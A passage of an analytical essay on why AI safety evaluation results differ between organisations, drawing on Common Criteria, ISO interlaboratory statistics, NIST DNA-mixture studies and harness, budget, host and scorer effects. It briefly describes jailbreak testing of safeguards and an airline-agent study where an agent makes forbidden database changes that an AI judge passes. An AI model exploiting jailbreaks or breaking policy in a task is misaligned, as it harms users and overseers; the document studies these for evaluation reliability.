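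The total of 615 combines errors with permitted variations and includes products without a certificate, so it should not be read as a count of certification failures. The samples came from volunteers and may have differed from the documents vendors submitted for certification. D'Amore and colleagues also could not see how each system read other systems' documents. They would have preferred every vendor to export the same fictional patient's record, because using different patients makes it harder to tell whether a variation comes from the product or the case.

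Their study also worked partly like an interoperability event. The team held ten group calls to go through the problems with vendors and ask how each vendor handled them. It showed each vendor its own results in private and shared only anonymous results with the group. Five organisations then sent in corrected samples.

### When the laboratories disagree

A laboratory also has to interpret the standard it tests against, so two laboratories may judge the same product differently. Governments have dealt with this problem under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products.

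Under Common Criteria, the vendor writes a "security target", which defines the part of the product under evaluation and the security properties it should have. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that document and passes its results to a national authority, called a scheme, which issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, other member governments accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation. In 2011, 15 of the 26 member countries could issue certificates, and the rest only accepted them.

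This depends on the laboratories reaching comparable results, and vendors doubted that they did. *Common Criteria Embrace, Reform, Extend*, a discussion draft that Intel (2011) published as its own white paper, lists among the common criticisms that evaluations often lacked "consistent objective results across evaluating laboratories". It gives no figures, but it offers the partial explanation that vendors used their security targets to set very specific limits on what a laboratory would examine. Two firewalls could therefore hold similar certificates even though the laboratories had evaluated quite different things.

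The draft's remedy was to rely more on protection profiles, which set the same requirements for every product of one type. The US scheme, NIAP, had come to a similar view. The standard grades evaluation depth from EAL1 to EAL7, and vendors usually aimed for EAL4. Owl Cyber Defense's *Common Criteria Evaluation Assurance Level and Data Diodes* quotes a statement in which NIAP concluded that the generic EAL4 requirements were not "achievable and repeatable in all cases" and had given buyers false assurance.

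In September 2012 the arrangement's management committee agreed to base its future work on profiles that governments, vendors and laboratories would write together. According to CCRA (2012), all members expected these profiles to help make results repeatable and comparable. The plan would also limit recognition of evaluations done without them to EAL2, and two nations objected to this limit.

According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement have, since September 2014, recognised certificates only if they are based strictly on a shared profile or go no higher than Evaluation Assurance Level 2 (EAL2). The earlier arrangement covered evaluations up to EAL4. Governments kept accepting one another's work where the tests were specific or fairly shallow, but stopped accepting deeper evaluations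 that left more to a laboratory's judgement.

Each national scheme oversees the laboratories in its own country, and the members also supervise one another. Before a new country can issue recognised certificates, experts from existing members observe its staff carrying out a real certification. Members also assess established schemes from time to time. The visiting experts can check that a scheme is competent and follows the agreed procedure, but they don't repeat the evaluation, so they can't tell whether two laboratories would reach the same result.

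Mutual recognition makes disagreements between laboratories harder to detect. One of its stated aims is to spare vendors duplicate evaluations, so two laboratories rarely have a reason to evaluate the same product. To measure their disagreements, somebody has to give several laboratories the same item and compare the results statistically.

### What a certificate costs and what it is worth

Delay is the most common complaint. In the mid-2000s, an EAL4 evaluation took one to two years and cost $300,000 to $750,000. NIST (2025) describes its cryptographic validation process as heavily manual and too slow to keep up with technology, and is working to automate it. Products change in the meantime. According to the draft that Intel published, even minor changes could lead to costly recertification, often leaving only an earlier version with a certificate. A buyer may then have to choose between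 the certified version and the one with the latest fixes.

A certificate can also cover less than its reader assumes. In *Faulty criteria*, Kash (2007) objected that Common Criteria evaluations mainly checked whether a product matched its design objectives, so a product could win approval without doing its job well or even securely. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised NIAP for offering no evidence that the evaluations improved security (FCW, 2006). NIST, by contrast, could at least count the flaws its laboratories had caught.

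Companies pay the laboratories that test their products, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient. AI auditors face the same difficulty. Accreditation and government review are meant to counter laboratories' leniency, but a reviewer who relies on a laboratory's report may not notice a carelessly run test. Paid laboratories did report flaws in 61% of modules, so payment doesn't stop them from finding fault, but the makers only had to repair these flaws. Staying independent is harder when a flaw is too expensive to fix and the laboratory has to refuse a pass.

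Errors in certification can spread because certified products often contain other certified products. CHESS (2025), a cybersecurity research project, mapped these dependencies among Common Criteria products and found that one component, ACT2Lite, was especially important. A vulnerability in such a component may affect the products that refer to it.

Reuse is also the main benefit. One cryptographic module can be part of hundreds of products, so a single careful test can serve all their buyers. NIAP (2023) promotes its scheme to government agencies by saying that they can buy a certified product without repeating the tests. Buyers do not need to attend an event, sign a non-disclosure agreement or understand the test logs.

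The evidence that certification improves results in ordinary use is modest. ONC, the US office that runs the health record programme, evaluated its own programme and found that adopting systems certified to its 2015 rules raised hospitals' engagement in exchanging data by 18%. In a later national survey, *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, fewer than a third of family doctors said they often received outside information automatically across the different types of data. Many of those who did receive it said it was hard to find or use.

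Certification would suit the parts of an AI evaluation that change slowly. A laboratory could certify that an organisation's scorer marks a set of recorded runs correctly, and the certificate would stay useful until the scorer or the rules changed. Harnesses are a poor fit because evaluators adjust them to get the best performance from each new model. A certificate that took a year to obtain would describe a setup nobody still used.

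## Comparing the laboratories themselves

When a certification laboratory tests a product, the buyer trusts that the laboratory did its job. When several organisations run the same evaluation on the same AI model, this tests the organisations themselves. As long as the model is the same, any difference between their results must come from chance or from how they ran the evaluation. Chemists, hospitals and forensic scientists routinely compare their laboratories in this way.

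*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17043, 2023), the international standard for organisers, calls this an interlaboratory comparison, in which two or more laboratories measure the same or similar items under conditions fixed beforehand. A proficiency test is one that judges each participant against criteria set in advance. A "laboratory" is any organisation that provides information based on experimental observation, and the item can be a data set as well as a physical sample. An AI company and a government institute that run Cybench on the same model would therefore qualify.

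A comparison can also evaluate a measurement method. ISO/IEC notes that the organiser must then establish beforehand that the laboratories are competent, since otherwise a poor result might reflect careless work rather than the method. A proficiency test instead needs a clearly specified method, because a vague one can make a competent laboratory look bad. AI evaluation meets neither condition, since its methods are young and nobody has established which organisations run them well. A first joint exercise could show that results differ without showing whether the published instructions or the participants were at fault.

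### Who has to take part

Established fields have rules that require laboratories to participate. ILAC is the global association of the bodies that accredit laboratories. Its policy (ILAC, 2024) requires an accredited testing laboratory to take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons when they are available, appropriate and deemed necessary. The laboratory draws up a participation plan, which the accreditation body assesses before granting accreditation. After a poor result, the accreditation body looks for evidence of prompt corrective action. Where no suitable scheme exists, the laboratory has to justify another way of checking its results, and a small comparison organised by a few laboratories can be enough.

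How often a laboratory should take part depends on risk. The factors ILAC lists include staff turnover, the stability of the technique and how others will use the results. AI evaluators change their harnesses with each new model and supply evidence for decisions about dangerous capabilities, so by these criteria they would need frequent comparisons.

ISO/IEC 17043 requires organisers to be impartial, to tell their clients in advance what they intend to publish, and to keep participants' identities confidential unless the participant or the client agrees otherwise. They may publish findings for research only if readers cannot identify anyone, even by inference. This is easy with 100 hospital laboratories, but with five AI companies, a single remark about an unusual harness could identify a participant.

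### Two sources of disagreement

The mathematics comes from another standard, ISO 5725. The current edition of its second part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), distinguishes trueness from precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results comes to the true or accepted value, and precision is how closely the results agree with one another, so a group of laboratories can agree closely and still be wrong.

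Precision has two levels. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, with the same operator and equipment and within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories run the test. Both rest on a simple model, set out in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021), a reprint of the standard's previous edition:

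y = m + B + e

Here y is a single result, m is the general average, B is the laboratory's own bias, and e is the random error of one run. A laboratory whose scorer counts borderline answers as unsafe has a positive B every time it runs the test. If the model happens to refuse a few more prompts on one run than on the next, the difference belongs to e. The two parts vary independently, so their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

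reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the biases of different laboratories have a standard deviation of 4 points. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(4² + 1.5²), or about 4.3 points. If every laboratory averages ten runs, the random part shrinks to about 0.5 points, but the total falls only to 4.0 because averaging doesn't reduce a laboratory's bias. An AI lab that calculates an error bar from its own repeated runs has measured only repeatability, so the error bar will be too narrow for comparing its score with another lab's.

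### Five laboratories and one model

Imagine that five laboratories test the same model on 400 prompts and report the percentage of unsafe responses. Laboratories A to D report 12, 13, 11 and 14%, and laboratory E reports 27%.

Organisers of proficiency tests commonly express each result as a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

In this formula, x is the laboratory's result and X is the value assigned to the item. The denominator, σ, is the standard deviation the organiser expects among laboratories performing the test correctly. By convention, a score within 2 of zero is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 away from zero is a warning, and one more than 3 away requires action.

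Nobody knows the model's true rate of unsafe responses, so the organiser might calculate X and σ from the five results. The ordinary mean is 15.4%, higher than four of the five results, and the standard deviation is 6.6 points. Laboratory E's z-score is then 1.76, which counts as acceptable. With five laboratories, this method cannot produce a z-score above 1.79, even if one laboratory reports 100%, because an extreme result also increases the standard deviation that the formula divides by.

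Robust estimates avoid this problem by giving extreme results little influence. The median of the five results is 13%. The results differ from it by 1, 0, 2, 1 and 14 points, and the median of those differences is 1 point. Multiplying this by about 1.48 gives the scaled median absolute deviation, about 1.5 points, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

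| Laboratory | Unsafe responses | Ordinary z-score | Robust z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| B | 13% | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| C | 11% | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| D | 14% | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| E | 27% | 1.8 | 9.4 |

ISO 5725 includes an outlier check, Grubbs' test, which compares the ordinary score with limits that depend on the number of laboratories. For five laboratories, the limits are 1.715 at the 5% level and 1.764 at the 1% level. Laboratory E's score, 1.763 before rounding, falls between them. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, such a result is a "straggler" and stays in the data if nobody can explain it. If the score had been 0.002 higher, E would have been an outlier, and the statistician would have discarded its result.

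Chance doesn't explain the gap between E and the other laboratories. If the true rate is 13%, the sampling error for 400 prompts is √(0.13 × 0.87 / 400), or about 1.7 points, and the results from A to D are no more scattered than that. The difference between 13% and E's 27% is about five times its own standard error. This calculation allows for each laboratory drawing different prompts, so it overstates the variation expected from chance if all five used the same 400. In that case, the only randomness would be in the model's responses and the scoring.

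Laboratory E's result is therefore a divergence, but E isn't necessarily wrong, because its scorer may catch unsafe responses that the other four miss. The statistics only locate the divergence. To find its cause, the laboratories need further runs in which they change one component at a time. Under ISO 5725, the organising panel also asks whether a discordant result stems from a defect in the written method. Postel asked much the same question when the first TCP programs rejected one another's packets.

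### Why five is too few

Five laboratories are enough to spot an extreme result, but they give only a rough idea of how much laboratories normally differ. With all five included, the variance of the results is about 43. Sampling accounts for roughly 3 of that, which leaves a between-laboratory standard deviation of about 6.3 points. This estimate depends entirely on laboratory E, because the other four vary less than sampling alone would predict and give an estimate of zero.

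A planning table in the Bureau of Indian Standards text shows that, when differences between laboratories dominate, an estimate of the reproducibility standard deviation from five laboratories can be off by about two-thirds, at a 95% probability level. If the true figure were 3 points, the estimate could fall anywhere from 1 to 5. Having each laboratory run the test four times instead of twice barely reduces this error. With 10 laboratories the possible error falls to 45%, and with 40 it falls to 22%, though few AI evaluations have 40 organisations able to run them.

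Robust estimates are also unstable in small groups. If A had reported 11% instead of 12%, a difference of four prompts out of 400, the scaled median absolute deviation would have doubled to about 3 points. E's z-score would have dropped from 9.4 to 4.7, still far outside the acceptable range.

An organiser can avoid estimating σ from so few results by choosing it in advance. If the people who will use the scores can tolerate a standard deviation of 3 points, the organiser sets σ at 3 before the event, and no participant's result can change it. This fits the definition of a proficiency test, which requires criteria set beforehand. The assigned value X can come from a smaller group of expert laboratories, though for a new AI evaluation someone would first have to decide which laboratories count as experts.

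ISO 5725's method applies only to results on a continuous scale. A percentage from 400 prompts is close enough to continuous, but a verdict such as "below the danger threshold" is not. Forensic laboratories often have to give such verdicts as well as numbers.

### The same DNA data, different answers

NIST ran two large comparisons of how forensic laboratories interpret DNA mixtures, which are samples that contain DNA from more than one person. *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (Butler, Kline and Coble, 2018) describes both. NIST distributed data files instead of biological samples, so differences in laboratory equipment could not affect the results. An AI event could similarly give every participant the same recorded model responses to score.

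The files contained charts in which each peak marks a DNA variant at one site in the genome. A person usually has one or two variants at each site, so a mixture from two people usually has no more than four peaks per site. The height of each peak indicates roughly how much DNA carries that variant. An analyst has to work out which peaks came from which person, then calculate how rare the resulting profile is.

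The first study, MIX05, took place in 2005. Ninety-four laboratories enrolled, and 69 returned results on four mock sexual assault cases, each involving a mixture of a woman's and a man's DNA. The organisers supplied the victim's profile and asked the laboratories to work out the attacker's.

Case 1 contained three parts of the victim's DNA to one part of the attacker's. At one site, the victim had variants 19 and 21 and the attacker had 20 and 22. Every laboratory that reported a result there got it right. At another site, the victim had 15 and 16 and the attacker had 16 and 17. Because they shared variant 16, many laboratories reported only 17 for the attacker.

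Such choices add up over 13 sites. Seven laboratories that analysed the same data files and used frequencies for the same population reported statistics ranging from about 1 in 435,000 to about 1 in 1.2 quadrillion, a spread of more than nine orders of magnitude. This was partly because the laboratories used different thresholds below which they treated a peak as noise. One laboratory with a threshold of 75 units worked out the attacker's variants at all 13 sites, while another with a threshold of 150 fully worked them out at two. The second laboratory's greater caution is defensible, but a jury would have heard a very different number. In Case 2, where most of the DNA came from the attacker, almost all laboratories identified his profile correctly.

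The second study, MIX13, involved 108 laboratories and five harder cases in 2013. For Case 4, a mixture of two people, the organisers told everyone to use the same thresholds, but the results still varied widely. At one site the victim had only variant 12, and a small peak appeared at 11. The peak could have come from the attacker, from a common artefact of the copying process, or from both. Among 61 laboratories that used the same general method and supplied details, 19% left the site out, 38% applied a simplified formula, 35% concluded that the attacker had variants 11 and 12, and 8% allowed for more than one combination.

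This result suggests that fixing one setting, such as the token budget, may not be enough to make AI evaluations comparable. Experts using identical thresholds, the setting that had seemed an obvious cause of the earlier spread, still had to make other choices that the instructions didn't cover.

Analysts within the same laboratory also disagreed. In one laboratory, ten analysts using the same protocol examined Case 5. Five called the evidence inconclusive, three excluded a particular suspect, and two included him. In another laboratory, all 25 analysts called the case inconclusive, which Butler and colleagues attribute to training and technical leadership. A single result from an organisation may therefore depend on who did the analysis.

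### When most laboratories are wrong

Case 5 involved a ski mask found near a bank robbery. Four people had contributed equal amounts of DNA, and the organisers had chosen them so that no site showed more than four variants, as if only two people had contributed. They also supplied three suspects' profiles. Two were real contributors, and the third, 5C, was a non-contributor whose profile the organisers had constructed from variants that the real contributors carried.

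Of the 108 laboratories, 74 wrongly included 5C, 27 called his case inconclusive, and only 7 correctly excluded him. The laboratories that included him gave statistics from 1 in 9 to 1 in 344,000, mostly around 1 in 200,000. An organiser who took the majority's answer as correct would have marked the 7 laboratories that excluded him as failures.

Most of those 74 laboratories used a method called the combined probability of inclusion, which estimates what share of the population would fit the mixture. Many assumed the method was safe to use whenever all the peaks were above a threshold, even though extra peaks that matched none of the suspects showed that somebody else's DNA was present. Sharing a method made the laboratories more consistent, but it also led them to make the same mistake.

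Different data helped some laboratories avoid the error. The organisers provided results from two commercial testing kits. Three of the 90 laboratories that used one kit excluded 5C. Four of the 18 that used the other did so, because that kit covered an additional site where one of 5C's variants was missing. One laboratory also reached the right answer by using software that calculates probabilities for the whole mixture.

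It is fair to object that the organisers designed the test to mislead. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that such a combination of profiles is highly improbable in real life, and they warn against using the study to condemn all past work on DNA mixtures. NIST added in *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018) that the study was not a rigorous measure of laboratory performance, partly because some participants skipped the second review that a real case would receive. The 69% inclusion rate for 5C is therefore not an error rate for casework, but this one example is enough to show that a majority of qualified laboratories can agree on a wrong answer.

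### What changed afterwards

MIX05 influenced national guidelines published in 2010. Three years later, MIX13 still found wide variation within and between laboratories, so publishing a better specification had not been enough to make them consistent.

After MIX13, US laboratories moved towards probabilistic software for complex mixtures, and some began giving their analysts regular practice cases. The software seems to interpret the evidence better. A later reanalysis, *NIST inter laboratory studies involving DNA mixtures MIX13 modern analysis*, found that any of four such programs could handle Cases 1 to 4 without difficulty, whereas the older inclusion method failed on Cases 2 and 3.

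The comparisons helped change practice, but only a further comparison can show whether the changes reduced disagreement between laboratories. *DNAmix 2021*, a study of laboratories' policies and casework, reports that no earlier large independent study had measured how much laboratories' results varied on representative DNA mixtures with current software.

Laboratories appear far more accurate in routine proficiency tests than in MIX13. Bille, Coble and colleagues (2022), in *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation*, quote a draft NIST review that counted 80 false negatives and 18 false positives among 110,408 possible responses, less than one error in a thousand. Difficulty probably explains much of the gap, since MIX13's organisers designed Case 5 to mislead. An event that used only easy AI evaluations could likewise find excellent agreement and miss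 the divergences that matter. The proficiency results also call for caution because participants know they are being tested.

### Special treatment and blind samples

A laboratory that fails a proficiency test may lose business or its licence, so it has a motive to handle the test sample more carefully than a patient's. It might assign its best technician, repeat the measurement several times or ask another laboratory for the answer. The test then measures how well the laboratory can perform under scrutiny, which may be better than how it performs on patients' samples.

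US clinical laboratories used these tactics often enough that federal rules now address each one. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, the staff who normally do the work must test proficiency samples alongside patients' samples, by the usual method and the usual number of times. Laboratories may not discuss their results with one another before the reporting deadline, or send the samples elsewhere for analysis. The law originally required that a laboratory that intentionally sent a sample away lose its certificate for at least a year. Congress made that penalty discretionary in 2012, after cases in which staff had followed their normal routine of sending certain samples out for confirmation.

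Unlike a bake-off, a comparison of laboratories bans participants from discussing results, because early conversation would make the results agree and hide the differences the organiser wants to find. An AI event meant both to compare labs and to help them debug would have to collect everyone's results before the debugging starts.

An inspector cannot easily tell how much care a technician took, so rules about routine handling are hard to enforce. A blind sample solves this by reaching the laboratory as ordinary work. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control described sending prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories through methadone clinics, as if they came from patients. Individual laboratories missed between 11% and 94% of the samples containing barbiturates. The paper concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples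 they knew were tests.

Laboratories can treat a test differently from routine work even when they are honest and face no penalty for failure. NIST kept participants in its DNA studies anonymous and asked them to treat the files as real cases. One laboratory still had four analysts examine the MIX05 data on two computer platforms and agree on a single conclusion, while others submitted results without their normal review.

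At an AI event, special treatment might mean assigning a company's best engineers to the shared evaluation, or running it ten times and submitting the best-looking score. This is a problem if the company puts less effort into the evaluations for its system cards, because agreement at the event would then be weak evidence for the published scores.

A partial remedy is to hide which items are duplicates. ISO 5725 suggests coded samples where operators might let an earlier result influence a later one. The organiser of an AI testing event could offer several models under code names and include one of them twice. A laboratory that didn't know which two were identical could not adjust their scores to match, so the difference between those scores would be a fair measure of its repeatability. The code names might not work for long, since a developer could recognise its own model from the way it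 writes.

A fully blind test needs a customer who can commission the work without revealing its purpose. A developer could blind-test a private testing firm by submitting a model whose results other evaluators had already established. This is much harder with an AI company that tests its own unreleased models, because no outside customer sends it work. An organiser would instead have to rely on complete run logs and compare the effort recorded at the event with the effort behind the scores in the company's system card.

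## Why results on the same evaluation differ

Forensic scientists learned how far their laboratories disagree by sending them all the same data. AI evaluators seldom do this, so most of the evidence about their disagreements comes from published scores that happen to overlap and from experiments that changed only one part of an evaluation. This evidence bears on premise 4, that named safety evaluations resemble technical specifications. If they do, organisations' results should diverge, and an engineer should be able to find out why.

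### How often published scores conflict

*Evaluation Cards*, the catalogue of about 102,000 results, covers 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party has reported a result. If only one lab runs a test, nobody finds out that another lab would have got a different score, whereas phone owners complain when their phones can't connect to each other.

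Among the remaining 1.8% of pairs, parties' scores differ by more than 5% of the scale in only 7.2% of pairs, but in 94 of 181 "metric groups" (51.9%). These two figures seem to contradict each other.

The gap between 7.2% and 51.9% comes mostly from their different denominators. The 1.8% is about 900 pairs, and 7.2% of those is about 65. A metric group is narrower, because at least two organisations must have reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. Only 181 groups qualified, so most of the 900 pairs probably had no comparable scores, yet they count as agreement in the 7.2% figure. One pair can have several metrics, so 94 divergent groups can come from about 65 pairs. The 51.9% is a better measure of how often comparable scores conflict, though the 181 groups are not a random sample.

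Some of the 94 conflicts may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks, two runs with the same setup would differ by more than 5 points about 58% of the time. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a difference of 3 points would be hard to explain by chance, but it would not count as a conflict in the catalogue.

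Other conflicts may come from comparing different tests or different models. The catalogue's software has to recognise different spellings of a benchmark's name, and in a check of 200 names it was right 77.4% of the time. A wrong match can make two tests look like one test with conflicting scores. In the catalogue, one organisation reports that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and another reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

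A more convincing case is GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, a gap about eight times its standard error. Readers can't tell from the catalogue what caused the gap, because 95% of its GPT-5 results lack the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are) or the limit on output length. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

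The 51.9% figure shows that conflicting scores are common enough to be worth explaining, but it is not a divergence rate for safety evaluations. Few of the catalogue's benchmarks test safety, and most of its 18 categories are subjects such as mathematics, law and finance.

### Different questions under one name

The simplest cause is that two organisations asked different questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests.

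OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. OpenAI and Google used an early version with slightly different questions and asked the model to pick one correct answer. Anthropic used the version that SecureBio, the test's maker, now recommends, which is considerably harder because the model must identify every correct answer.

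| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% |

In OpenAI's report, o3 appeared to be no better at virology than its predecessor, but in SecureBio's test it scored 9 points higher. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on OpenAI's easier format may have reached a ceiling, so the format could no longer distinguish the two models. The questions also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

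SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored any instructions. Mixing versions is still hard to avoid. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's results to make them easier to interpret, but they note that the only scores available came from the harder format.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers testing whether models resist harmful requests often run only part of a published set of prompts, sometimes as few as 40, and frequently don't document how they chose them. Two papers that name the same dataset may therefore have few prompts in common.

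### The text around the question

Two teams using the same questions can send a model different text. Input to a chat model should follow a fixed format, called a chat template, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Many developers also add a system message, which gives the model standing instructions.

Beyer and colleagues measured how much setup details matter by running one automated jailbreak, a method of getting a model to comply with harmful requests, against a small open model. They varied the template, the numerical precision of the model's weights and the filter on the attack text, using only settings a competent researcher might choose. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% without the system message.

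The smaller differences may be partly noise. The team calculated that 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 42% to 58%. The drop to 47% is harder to explain as noise. A developer who tested only that setup would report a much safer model, even though the model hadn't changed.

### Harnesses and budgets

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run so that the model keeps the information it needs. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

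The harness can also affect the results of safeguard tests. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that kept the jailbreak in place across turns. A tester who typed in requests one at a time might have judged the same safeguards stronger.

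Two harnesses can produce different scores because one is slower and the model runs out of time. On *Terminal-Bench*, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's models scored much higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in Terminus-2 under the default time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) shows that most of the gap disappeared when the models had longer to work, so the difference was mainly that Terminus-2 was slower. Two labs that saw only their final scores could easily have blamed Terminus-2's tools or prompts.

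Token budgets can matter just as much. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests, run with the security firm Irregular, that allowed 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates on AISI's tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI warned that a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might therefore solve 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold. At the highest limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so a serious attacker could afford many.

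OpenAI cites a later AISI result from simulated networks, where raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score at that budget was a lower bound on what the model could do.

The effect of a larger token budget varies by subject. AISI later tested models on seven benchmarks, and The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports gains of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, extra tokens made no difference. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, so cyber evaluations are especially sensitive to the budget.

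Newer models also gain more from large token budgets than older ones. AISI measures progress partly by time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models' time horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. Two organisations could therefore test the same series of models, each with a consistent method, and disagree about how fast the danger is growing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish a curve of scores at different budgets and compare models at matching points on it.

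### The same weights on different hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies other than the developer host the model on their own servers. In principle every host offers the same model, so comparing their results on the same evaluation can help show how much the serving software matters.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives an unusually complete account of one failure. vLLM is a free program for running language models. An engineer used it to run Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and sent it 4,000 test requests. The test checks whether the model makes valid tool calls, which are structured requests to use a tool such as a search engine. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid calls. The engineer's copy produced 218.

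The engineer found three causes:

- **A missing marker.** Kimi's template needed an extra setting to add the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the settings that the template's code explicitly declared, and this one wasn't declared. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
- **A changed data type.** vLLM converted empty messages into lists. The template expected text, so it printed the list's brackets and labels into the prompt.
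- **A strict parser.** The model sometimes labelled a tool call "search:2" when the official format required a longer label. vLLM's parser then failed and threw away the whole call.

Moonshot corrected its template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. A new run produced about 1,000 valid calls (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). In most of the remaining errors, the model called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting what the model can write, and it also rewrites badly formatted labels from earlier in the conversation. A score obtained through that service therefore reflects both the model's weights and Moonshot's repairs.

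This closely resembles the checksum failure of 1979. In both cases, each side's software was reasonable on its own, the fault appeared only when the two were used together, and people from both sides had to inspect the raw messages to find it. The engineer could tell at once that something was wrong because Moonshot had published its own results on the same requests.

Moonshot had built that test to check hosts. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of it, sends a host the official prompts and compares the replies with Moonshot's baseline. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results dated 15 November 2025 for a later model, K2 Thinking. Moonshot's official service made 1,958 valid tool calls, its faster official service made 1,984, and a host called Fireworks made 1,703. The gap between the first service and Fireworks was about ten times the gap between Moonshot's own two services.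 All of Fireworks' calls were valid, but it made fewer of them, and the comparison treats Moonshot's behaviour as correct.

Moonshot later investigated complaints about K2 Thinking's benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company traced a significant share of them to users' sampling settings, then found that differences between hosts were also "widespread". The company has since published six checks, each aimed at a different kind of fault. One uses long mathematical answers because some memory bugs and the effects of compressing the weights don't show up in short ones. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

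Moonshot has a commercial interest in showing that its own service is the most faithful, but independent evaluators also take the problem seriously. Before testing an open model, METR looks for a host with "stable, correct inference", according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A faulty host is particularly misleading in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a model that can't use its tools looks harmless.

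### Two scorers, one set of runs

Applying two scorers to the same recorded runs can isolate the effect of scoring. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) did this with tau2-bench, in which a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. The agent can change the company's database but must follow a written policy. Im ran 90 tasks with two models under four safeguard settings, three times each, giving 2,160 episodes.

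The benchmark's scorer checks whether the agent took the required actions and left the database in the correct final state. Companies that deploy such agents usually have no list of correct final states, so they use a second model to judge from the conversation whether the agent succeeded. Im used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scorer on only 56.2% of episodes.

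| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scorer passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Benchmark's scorer failed | 929 | 78 |

A lab that used the judge would report a success rate of 96%, while a lab that used the benchmark's scorer would report 53%. A judge that passed 96% of episodes at random would agree with the scorer about 53% of the time, and the real judge agreed with it only slightly more often. The judge's consistency is also less impressive than it sounds, because any judge that passes nearly every episode will nearly always give the same verdict when it grades an episode again.

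In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed all 11, even when the prompt included the policy. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but also failed most of the episodes that the agent had handled correctly.

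The benchmark's scorer isn't perfect either. It matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for the judge. The two human labellers worked for the same organisation and often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy. The main judge was a small model from April 2025, so a current model would probably do better. The experiment still shows that a scorer can be almost perfectly repeatable and badly wrong, and that rerunning it will not reveal the error.

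### Refusals and cheating

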